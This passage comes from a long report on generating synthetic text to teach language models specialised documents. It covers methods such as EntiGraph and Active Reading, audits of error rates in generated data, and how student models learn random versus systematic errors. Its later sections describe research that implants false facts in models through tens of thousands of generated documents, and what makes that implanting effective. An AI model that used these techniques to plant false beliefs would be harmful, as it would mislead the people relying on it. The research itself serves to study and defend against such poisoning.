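| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
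| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but correct document supplied | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Gains from paraphrasing levelled off early, even with far more text than Yang and colleagues had used. Missing facts don't explain why the other methods did worse than Active Reading. Lin and colleagues checked the generated texts for answers to 100 of the Wikipedia questions. The question-answer pairs contained the most answers, yet the student learned less from them than from Active Reading's texts. Active Reading's texts also overlapped less with one another, which supports the idea that a model needs to see facts in varied forms.

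On the Wikipedia questions, the trained student did as well as an untrained copy that was given the correct document. That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because a 70-billion-parameter model given the same documents scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning as well as recall, the untrained model with the document did far better than the student.

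The student also forgot many of the facts in the original set when the researchers added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles. It recovered them when the researchers raised the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then trained an 8B model on a trillion tokens generated from all of Wikipedia. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model 50 times its size. But its score fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on a maths test and from 48.0% to 39.4% on a programming test.

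*EVE* (2026) describes how developers later used Active Reading to adapt a model to a specialised field, Earth observation, which studies the planet through satellite and similar data. The developers also rewrote question-answer pairs based on documents so that each question made sense alone, because a student model that can't see the document can learn little from a question such as "Where was he born?"

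### Simpler prompts and trained generators

Asking a model to invent its own strategies may be unnecessary. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts based on research into how people learn. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher-style explanation. The generator applies each prompt to every document repeatedly. Tang and colleagues report that, with equal amounts of training text, this method matched or beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading at large scale. They suspect that the strategies a model proposes are often worse than the ones they chose by hand.

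They also compared their prompts with SEAL, a method that trains a model to write better training text for itself. The model writes texts about some passages, a copy of the model trains on those texts, and the copy's score on questions about the passages is the reward. With small amounts of text, SEAL's output can teach the model more than texts from GPT-4.1, but Tang and colleagues found that this output became repetitive as the amount grew. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to compute the reward, and a new domain lacks these.

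Generating more text can matter more than such refinements. SEAL's original test used five generated texts per passage. In the same setting, Tang and colleagues measured 58.2% accuracy with five texts per passage and 70.7% with 27.

### Getting past the plateau

More text eventually stops helping, though. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases, EntiGraph, Active Reading and question-answer pairs on QuALITY. They used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 700 million generated tokens. Performance levelled off below that of retrieval for all four methods, even when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text.

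Mixing question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents in equal parts removed the plateau. The student reached 67.0%, compared with about 65% for retrieval, and was still improving at 700 million tokens. Combining several kinds of document barely helped, so variety alone can't explain the gain. Han and colleagues think that documents mainly supply facts, while questions and answers teach the student how to recall them. To test this, they combined the QuALITY documents with questions about medical records, which contain nothing about QuALITY's stories. The student still did better than with documents alone, though questions about the stories worked best. Training on answers without a short explanation gave poor results. This may be why question-answer pairs did worse in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, who prompted for answers as concise as possible.

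Paraphrases and Active Reading texts differ in style but often cover the same topics, while EntiGraph's texts cover different topics in much the same style. The researchers made Active Reading texts vary in both style and topic by adding an instruction to focus on a particular generated question, which raised the student's score to about 68%.

Across two student models and three datasets (stories, medical records and financial filings), the full recipe beat retrieval in five of six cases. Combining the two improved on retrieval alone by an average of 9.1% in relative terms, so a score of 60% would become about 65%. The researchers estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 100 times as much generated text as source text to match retrieval on QuALITY, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 800 times as much. The Brazilian model, also with 14 billion parameters, matched retrieval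 on open questions with only 13 times as much, so the amount needed depends heavily on the documents and the test.

### Training generators for the job: SYNTH

All the methods above except SEAL prompt a general-purpose model. SYNTH, the dataset behind *It's All Training*, comes from a two-stage pipeline because its developers found that a single large model settled into a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even with rotating instructions.

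A leading model first writes a limited set of examples, which the developers use to fine-tune two generators, one for questions and one for answers with written reasoning. These generators then produce the training data at scale. For each question, a program randomly chooses the type, difficulty, language, style, kind of user and kind of result. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply. The answer generator receives the question, the source passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. The second passage lets an answer connect two documents, whereas EntiGraph relates only entities within a single document.

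The developers used the pipeline to adapt a 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications. Their sources were about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia and 90 million tokens of technical standards from 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body. From these they generated about 460 million tokens of factual, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. After fine-tuning, the model's score on TeleQnA, a multiple-choice telecommunications test, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Practice with the format may explain part of that gain, but a measure of the accuracy of the model's statements about 3GPP standards also rose, from 21.5% to 38.8%. Much of what the model wrote about the standards still lacked support.

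Claude Opus 4.5 also graded answers to 50 telecommunications questions on a 100-point scale. The model being adapted averaged 27.8 beforehand, 58.7 after training on data generated from Wikipedia alone, and 67.8 with the standards included. About three quarters of the gain came without the standards, even though they made up nearly all of the source text. The grades covered reasoning and answer quality as well as accuracy, so the model may have learned more about how to answer telecommunications questions than about the standards. The developers did not test a version with retrieval, which would be the natural alternative because the standards can be searched.

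The SYNTH paper fairly criticises EntiGraph and Active Reading for lacking a step that checks the generated facts, but SYNTH mainly relies on the same protection as EntiGraph, grounded generation.

### Is the student only copying its teacher?

The EntiGraph student, Llama 3 8B, probably learned more about the QuALITY texts than GPT-4, a much stronger model, could supply from memory. GPT-4 answered 51.30% of the questions without the texts. The student answered 56.22%, which would be unlikely if its training data had drawn only on GPT-4's memory of them.

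GPT-4 may still have passed on its interpretation of the texts. It had them in its context while writing, and with that access it could answer 86% of the questions. Its passages may have spelled out a character's motive or an author's attitude that Llama would have missed. This helps when the generator's interpretation is correct, but the student will also learn its misinterpretations. The result also doesn't show whether the method would work in a field where no available generator interprets texts much better than the student.

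Yang later tested this by replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the student. Trained on 334 million tokens from this generator, the student scored above GPT-4's own score of 51.30%. Scores were lower than with GPT-4's text at every size, but each doubling of the text added about as much. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on a stronger teacher, though a stronger one helps.

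Other experiments found different effects from using a larger generator. Lin and colleagues found that an 8B student scored 66.3% on the Wikipedia questions after training on text from an 8B generator and 62.3% with text from a 70B one. They suggest that a student learns best from text close to its own level. Han and colleagues found that the 70B generator wrote better documents but no better question-answer pairs. Differences between the tests may explain some of this variation. A small model can restate a date or a name from Wikipedia as accurately as a large one, but QuALITY's questions depend on understanding long stories.

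A model can even learn to generate the extra text without an outside teacher. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired related documents within a model's own pretraining data and trained that model to write one document of a pair from the other. They then trained a new model on the original data and the generated documents. According to Yang's thesis, this gave a 3-billion-parameter model about 43% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. But even the smallest version of the experiment used 10 billion tokens of real text, so a developer with a few hundred documents would still need a generator trained on other data.

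## How often is generated data wrong?

Published audits have found that anywhere from about 2% to more than half of generated examples are bad, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the auditors counted as bad. Such audits are fairly rare. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that most researchers judge generated data by whether it improves the student model and seldom examine the data itself.

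### What can be wrong with an example

Some generated text makes a claim that its source doesn't support. Yang and colleagues give an example from their work on bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model writes new documents based on existing ones. The original forum post complains that the baristas at a San Diego café can't make a really good espresso, but the generated document calls them amazing.

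In other examples, the question is good but the answer is wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of medical calculation problems, found one where GPT-4 had apparently confused two blood proteins, haemoglobin and albumin, and recorded a value that no patient could have. The audit also found an unanswerable question, which asked for a correction that doctors apply to sodium readings when blood sugar is high, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

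Reasoning can be faulty even when the answer is right. An explanation might justify the correct antibiotic by citing a penicillin allergy that the case doesn't mention. *Shape of Thought* (2025) notes that developers often check only the final answer, which lets such explanations through.

Laws and guidelines change, so an answer can be outdated. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who objects by email in February 2025 to a notice ending the lease. The objection is valid because the law has accepted email since 1 January 2025. The law previously required a signed letter, so a generator that learned the old rule would call the objection invalid.

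A dataset can be misleading even if every example in it is correct. A thousand generated cases of chest pain might include hundreds of heart attacks and not one torn aorta, which is rare but often fatal. Reading a sample won't reveal the gap unless the reader knows what should be there.

### Counting claims

The usual way to measure errors is to split the generated text into single claims, check each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports. Suppose a guideline prescribes drug Y twice a day for five days, and a generated article says to take it twice a day for seven. The article makes three claims (the drug, the frequency and the duration), and the guideline supports two of them, so the score is 67%. Someone checking whole sentences would mark the entire sentence wrong.

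*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) applies this method to doctors' notes that language models had rewritten. It calls the supported share precision and adds recall, the share of claims in the original note that the rewritten note still supports. Recall detects omissions. If the article about drug Y leaves out a warning about newborns, its precision stays the same but its recall falls.

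Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. A claim copied from an outdated guideline counts as supported, and a correct fact that the generator adds counts as unsupported if it isn't in the source.

Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per sentence or per document. If 5% of sentences are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 40% of ten-sentence documents will contain at least one error.

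### What a sample can show

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of tokens, so auditors check a random sample. Finding no errors in it doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of all examples is wrong, the chance that n random examples are all correct is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a fraction p of the generated examples are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So when a sample of n examples has no errors, the error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 150 examples with no errors, the true rate could still be 2%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such examples.

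When a sample of n examples does contain errors, the margin on the estimated error rate p is roughly 2√(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 10%, that is 6 percentage points either way with 100 examples and 3 points with 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

Both formulas assume that the examples are independent, which they often aren't. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test of five models on 59 questions about official texts whose publishers had later corrected a serious mistake. In 57% of their answers, the models gave neither the mistaken nor the corrected version. Of the 127 answers that gave one or the other, 57 (45%) gave the mistaken version. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 36% to 54%, but models tend to go wrong on the same questions, and allowing for that widens the interval to 31% to 60%. On three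 questions, all five models gave the mistaken version, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the error.

### Two checks of EntiGraph's text

EntiGraph generates text about how the people and things in a document relate. In the first of two checks on this text, the developers read a few of the source books, checked some of what GPT-4 had written about them, and found no errors. Without a sample size, we can't use this result to set an upper limit on the error rate.

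The later check, in Yang's thesis, was more informative. The researchers drew 150 random sentences from the 455 million tokens and labelled them by hand. They classed 53% as subjective, such as interpretations of a character or theme. The source articles supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so factual sentences, with a 95% interval of 88.9% to 98.6%. This estimate is based on only about four unsupported sentences, and the people who labelled the sample had helped to develop the method.

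Even a rate of 5.6% would mean many unsupported sentences in a corpus this large. If sentences average 25 tokens, the corpus has about 18 million sentences, of which about 8.5 million are factual. If the sample is representative, about 480,000 of the factual sentences lack support in the source, with an interval of 120,000 to 950,000. The central estimate averages about 1,800 unsupported sentences for each of the 265 source articles.

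The check doesn't show whether these are thousands of different errors or a few misreadings that GPT-4 repeated many times, because it covered less than one sentence per article. The difference matters a great deal for training. Checking many generated sentences about each of a few articles would be a better way to measure it.

Setting aside the subjective sentences also leaves a gap, because an interpretation can be a misreading too.

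### A generator that improved with more training

Yang and colleagues checked their bootstrapped pretraining data on a much larger scale. They built two versions of their 3-billion-parameter generator, one from 10 billion tokens of real web text and one from 50 billion, and had a language model look for factual errors in 10,000 documents from each. About a third of the documents contained nothing checkable, such as personal stories. Leaving these out raises the error rates (percent of documents):

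| Documents | With a factual error | With a factual error, checkable documents only |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, 10 billion tokens of real text | 15.09 | 23.0 |
| Generated, 50 billion tokens of real text | 8.65 | 12.7 |
| Real web text | 1.81 | 2.6 |

The larger version cut the error rate by over 40%, though its documents were still nearly five times as likely as real ones to contain an error. It had also trained for five times as long, so the improvement may not come from the extra text alone.

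The 15% is a rate per document and EntiGraph's 5.6% is a rate per sentence, so the lower figure doesn't show that EntiGraph's text is more accurate. At EntiGraph's rate, 44% of passages with ten factual sentences would contain an unsupported one. The definitions of an error also differ. The judge model received only the document and had to decide whether the facts in it were right, so it would miss any error it shared with the generator.

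### What experts find

Two audits of medical questions gave quite different results. In one, a clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version of the *MeditronFO* data and rejected ten (16.7%, interval 9% to 28%). The clinician found factual errors in six items, unsafe recommendations in four, and ambiguous questions, the most common fault, in ten. The developers then changed their procedure to prevent some of these errors, so the final data is probably better.

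Two healthcare professionals reviewed 145 generated question-answer pairs for *MedMosaic* (2026), a test built around medical audio. They rejected 4.8% and asked for minor revisions to another 22.8%, for reasons such as awkward wording or too much detail. The fault rate is about 5%, or about 28% if minor revisions count as faults.

Extracting information from real documents is easier than writing questions, and may produce fewer errors. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), a model extracted the facts and legal issues for legal training problems from real court cases. Among 50 of these problems, the researchers found only minor errors, apart from one problem that was unanswerable because the raw data lacked some information. That is 2% unanswerable, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

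Generated text in less widely used languages has additional kinds of errors. Native speakers who reviewed generated instructions for *InstructLR* (2025) found minor fluency problems in 26% of the examples in Bambara and 17% of those in Fulfulde, both West African languages. Another 2% of the Bambara examples and 1% of the Fulfulde ones contained invented or foreign words, including a Hindi word and a Russian one in the Bambara text.

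Comparisons between languages often use very few examples. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), native speakers rated 87% of English claims as good but 66% of Hindi ones. The researchers later decided that a wording issue in 13% of the Hindi claims was acceptable, which raises the Hindi figure to about 79%. With only 49 Hindi claims, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

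### How much grounding helps

Generators usually invent less when they are given a source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examined 189 exam answers by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old models. A law graduate found that 66.9% of the court precedents mentioned in the answers were invented or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the laws. All three models made fewer of these errors when given the text of the laws. The answers were not training data, but a generator writing legal examples without a source would make the same kinds of errors, and would probably do worst on case law.

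Grounding does less to prevent errors of interpretation. In the *MeditronFO* audit, the clinician found two factual errors among questions written from full guidelines and two among questions modelled on other exam questions. These counts are too small to compare, but two judge models that checked 200 items of each kind found more factual errors in the guideline questions (13% to 14%, against 7% to 10%). Turning a guideline into a patient case with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones requires much more than copying. The judge models may also have marked some content as wrong when it correctly followed a guideline.

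The error rate is probably also higher when the source text is harder. The EntiGraph paper credits its clean first check to GPT-4's ability, and expects more hallucination with harder material such as a complex research paper.

### When the checker is wrong

Language models do much of this checking because experts are expensive, but they miss a good deal. The *MeditronFO* developers gave the clinician's 60 items to two judge models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B:

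| Fault | Items the clinician flagged | Of these, Gemini flagged | Of these, Gemma flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The judges were better at spotting bad items than at identifying what was wrong with them. Gemini gave a poor score on at least one criterion to nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, but also to 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. The estimated error rate can also depend heavily on which judge is used. In a sample of 200 generated patient cases, Gemini reported factual errors in 26% and Gemma in 8%.

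Automatic checks seem to be weaker still in some languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline for checking test questions translated into South Asian languages. Native speakers reviewed a sample of the questions that passed and judged 26.9% of them invalid, mostly because of untranslated terms, mistranslations, and missing or repeated text. They judged 95.9% of the Nepali questions valid, but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones.

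Giving the judge a reference answer helps but introduces other mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model agreed with human reviewers on 88.3% of answers about Korean statutes. The judge tended to accept vague answers that didn't name the responsible ministry, and to reject correct answers that gave more detail than the official one. Automatic correction also makes mistakes. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) tested a procedure that replaces invented statutes with the closest real ones. Three legal practitioners found that it chose the right statute just over 80% of the time. In the other cases it inserted a real law that didn't fit, which is harder to notice than an invented one.

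Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Native speakers rating generated Luxembourgish text for *LuxIT* (2025) agreed no more often than chance would predict. When clinicians compared pairs of medical answers for *MeditronFO*, their agreement on which was safer was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result of an audit by a single expert, like the one of the 60 medical items, therefore depends partly on how strict that expert is.

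## What does a model learn from wrong examples?

How much harm wrong examples do depends on the kind of error as well as the error rate. A student model can average out random errors and end up more accurate than its training data, but it learns systematic errors, which the generator repeats whenever a certain kind of case comes up.

### Why random errors can cancel out

Suppose a generator labels short descriptions of patients as "urgent" or "not urgent". Among patients who fit one particular description, a share p really are urgent. If the generator flips each label at random with probability r, the share of these patients who get the label "urgent" is:

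p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

The first term counts urgent patients who keep the right label, and the second counts other patients whose label has flipped. If 90% are urgent and 20% of labels flip, 74% of the labels will be "urgent". With 40% flips, 58% will be. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the better answer survives:

share labelled "urgent" − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2)

As long as r is below one half, the better answer is still the more common one. A student that learns these frequencies and always gives the more common answer will therefore respond exactly like a student trained on perfect labels.

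However, the student needs more examples to reach the same result when some labels are flipped. With 40% flips, the gap between the two labels is a fifth of its original size. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, so the student needs roughly 25 times as many as with clean labels. With 20% flips, it needs about 2.8 times as many.

Training pushes the probability a language model gives each answer towards that answer's frequency in the data. A developer can set the model to always give the most probable answer (a low "temperature"). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that this setting can make a model better than everyone it learned from. They also trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than any player in them.

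When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can learn the right one despite a much higher error rate, because the errors are spread across different wrong answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with 100 simulated sources of facts about fictional people and places. Each source was right about a random 20% of the facts and had its own false version of the rest. After training on 10 million paragraphs from these sources, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered over 80% of questions correctly. When it instead picked answers in proportion to their probability, it was only about as accurate as the sources.

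### Why systematic errors remain

Suppose the generator always labels one kind of urgent patient "not urgent". For those patients, r is 1 and the formula gives 1 − p, so the wrong answer is the more common one. Generating more examples only increases the student's confidence in it.

A generator can have this problem even when its overall error rate is low. It might label 97% of patients correctly but mislabel every patient who has a heart attack without chest pain. Whether errors cancel out depends on the error rate within each kind of case.

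Taking a majority vote makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose a generator answers each yes/no question five times, and 10% of its answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five answers are wrong is:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If a generator answers each question five times, and each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong on about 0.9% of questions. If the generator instead gives the same wrong answer five times on one question in ten, the majority is wrong on 10%. Real generators make both kinds of error. If 10% of answers are wrong and half of those come from questions that the generator always gets wrong, the majority is wrong on about 5.1% of questions, nearly all of which are the ones it always gets wrong.

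A single generator is riskier than the 100 simulated sources because it writes the whole dataset and may misunderstand a topic the same way every time. Using several generators helps only if they misunderstand different things. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can't correct.

To recover from random errors, the student also needs other examples that contradict them. If a dataset gives a drug's dose only once and gets it wrong, the error affects the student the same way whether or not it was random. A random error can also become systematic when a developer generates data in several steps. If a generator misreads a dose while summarising a guideline, and the developer then has it write fifty texts from that summary, all fifty will probably repeat the wrong dose.

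### Random errors in real training data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that added random errors to training data for three models: GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. In one task, the models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers either flipped some of the labels or added spelling errors to about a tenth of the words in some of the reviews. They then tested every model on the same clean data (percent correct):

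| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Spelling errors, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 | 90.91 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 | 94.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 |

Wrong labels did far more harm than spelling errors, which barely mattered. The other two tasks, answering questions about a passage and translating from English to French, showed broadly the same pattern. When the researchers replaced 40% of the right answers in the question-answering training data with random answers from elsewhere in that data, Qwen2's score on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, fell from 68.0 to 49.7.

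This fits the experience with back-translation, where student models learned well from clumsy inputs. But it doesn't show that a wrong label is worse than an equally serious error in the input, since a misspelled review is still easy to understand, while a flipped label reverses what the example teaches.

Qwen2 fell almost to the 50% that guessing would give, even though all the flip rates were below one half. At those rates, a student with enough data should have learned the better label every time. The likely explanation is that students learn label frequencies but also memorise individual examples, including the wrong ones, when data is limited and they are trained for long enough.

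These models are small and old, and some results are erratic. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none. On question answering, it scored 79.0 with 20% of answers swapped, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. Differences between training runs probably explain much of this variation, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

### Realistic errors do more harm

Flipping labels at random is convenient for an experiment, but real labelling errors usually depend on the example being labelled. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of error by training BERT, an older language model often used for classification, to sort news into categories. With four categories and 70% of the labels replaced at random, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%.

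The right label can still be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. If 70% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over three wrong categories, each wrong category gets about 23% of the labels, while the right one gets 30%.

To study realistic errors, Zhu and colleagues used news in Hausa and Yorùbá, two African languages, labeled by simple rules. One rule assigned the category "Africa" to articles that named an African country or capital, so it would presumably give the same wrong label to every sports report that mentions Nairobi. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with human labels.

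The researchers also recorded how well BERT fitted each training example. With random errors, it fitted the correct labels long before it memorised the wrong ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the damage. With rule-based errors, it learned right and wrong labels at similar rates, because the wrong ones also followed a pattern.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the Hausa dataset had 2,045 training examples and the four-category one had 108,000. Errors have much more room to average out in the larger dataset. How BERT fitted the labels is better evidence that the type of error matters, though dataset size could have affected the fit too.

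### One false rule, applied consistently

A more direct test holds the amount of error constant and changes only its type. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they all followed the same false rule for that type of problem.

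Krestnikov measured what a model had learned by dividing the probability the model assigned to the correct solution by the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and every wrong one the error method could have produced. A model that just copies the frequencies in its data scores 50%.

| Measure, in a model with 86 million parameters | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability on the correct solution | 59.0% | 48.8% |
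| Problems solved correctly when writing its own solution | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The model modestly preferred true solutions to ones with random errors, but it did not prefer them to solutions that followed the false rule. The false-rule solutions were slightly shorter, which explains most of the shortfall below 50%. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, preferring the true solution in about 54% to 57% of pairs with random errors and 49% to 51% of pairs with a false rule. When the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, a small model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

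Examples that follow a false rule do more harm than examples with random errors, and the gap is larger when the model writes its own solutions. Random errors spread the remaining probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one without having a majority. A false rule puts all of the remaining probability on one wrong answer, so the correct answer needs a majority to come first.

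Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on the main dataset, even against random errors. Models did prefer the truth to one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper also claimed that models reject complicated false rules more readily than simple ones, but he withdrew the claim when better measurements did not support it. Despite these caveats, the main result agrees with the derivation above. Training on next-word prediction does little to make a model prefer a true pattern to an equally common false one.

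### False facts repeated across many documents

EntiGraph's text may repeat the same misreading many times, which would account for some of its unsupported sentences. Experiments that deliberately teach models false facts show how such repetition can affect them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on false claims, using a method much like those for teaching a model a small set of documents. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A generator then planned and wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They did this separately for 24 false facts.

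A model might repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so they tested "belief" in several ways. By belief they mean that a model treats the claim like its other knowledge:

- **Use in other tasks.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A model that had absorbed the false temperature would use it without any mention of it in the question.
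- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
- **Internal activity.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, and checked how it classified the new claim.

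Most of the false facts passed most of these tests. A model that was only told the false fact in its instructions used it in other tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The trained models usually defended it, sometimes with supporting details from the generated documents. Extra reasoning did little to change this. For example, a Qwen model trained on the cake claim noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

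### Which false facts take hold

How firmly models adopted a false claim depended most on how plausible it was. They adopted invented news events most firmly, followed by plausible technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

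A stricter probe supported the same conclusion. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of the invented events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training also predicted fairly well whether the model would adopt the claim.

Slocum and colleagues then tested what makes the documents effective. They started with documents that contradicted the false story in places, only hinted at the claim and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. A model revised these to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them state the claim more directly, substantially strengthened the trained model's belief. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Attributing the claim to famous institutions,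 invented ones or nobody made no clear difference.

This makes sense if a student learns mainly from how often and how consistently its data supports an answer. A vague document barely raises the frequency of the false answer, and an inconsistent one may support the true answer instead, but an unfilled placeholder has neither effect.

Using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but made it much more likely to apply the false fact in other tasks. EntiGraph and Active Reading also use varied rewriting to teach student models true facts, so they should teach a generator's misreadings just as well.

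The amounts of text are comparable too. Models typically began to learn false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. EntiGraph produced an average of 1.7 million tokens for each source text, and the Brazilian project about 390,000 for each guideline. Only part of that text concerns any one fact, so most misreadings would be repeated far less than the cake claim was. But a student may need less repetition to learn an error about an obscure guideline, because it has little existing knowledge that contradicts the error. A misread dosage rule is also much more plausible than an inverse cube law of gravity.

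A stronger student model seems no less likely to learn false facts from its training data. In tests of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned the false facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1 learned them especially well. It was trained on generated conversations because its developer's service did not accept plain documents.

### What passing the tests means

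Later experiments support some of these conclusions and complicate others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, repeated several of the tests on the newer but smaller Qwen3-8B, training 25 copies on one false fact each. They also used a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared much less often when a model processed the false claim it had been trained on than when it processed one it hadn't. The model therefore doesn't seem to have represented the claim as false internally while repeating it. The training also weakened the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones, though their scores on general tests hardly changed.

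An implanted belief can pass the tests without working like ordinary knowledge in every respect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, implanted a belief that passed similar tests but did not influence the model's later training as they expected. They suggest that generated documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding existing ones. This is only mildly reassuring for domain adaptation, because errors about unfamiliar material mostly create new associations.

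### Does it help to label a claim as false?

A developer who suspects that some documents contain errors might keep them and add a warning. A model easily applies such a warning when it reads it in its input, but largely fails to apply it after being trained on the same text.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents containing invented claims, each preceded and followed by strongly worded warnings that its contents were untrue. Across four sets of claims, the trained models treated the content as fictional in only about 9% of their answers. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The models rejected this in 22% of answers, the same share as without the warnings.

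A possible reason is that the warning takes up only a small part of the text. The model has to predict every word of the document, and most of those words describe the claim as true. When someone later asks about the race, the question doesn't include the warning.

Penman got much better results by changing the training process. He built a module that adjusts each update to the model's weights so that the model learns the content as fiction. With this module and no written warnings, the models rejected the false content in 76% to 94% of answers. But the module took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips to train, and it works only for one model and one type of warning. Penman also tried training the model to match the answers of a copy that is given the warning. This method did at least as well on the two sets he tested (95% and 100%), but it needs a new set of questions for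 each false claim.

Under some conditions, models can learn to give less weight to statements from an unreliable source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) put one of two meaningless tags in front of statements about who various code names referred to. In the first stage of training, statements with one tag always agreed with the question-answer pairs in the data, and statements with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw new statements, each with one of the two tags, and no questions. It learned more from the statements with the tag that had been reliable.

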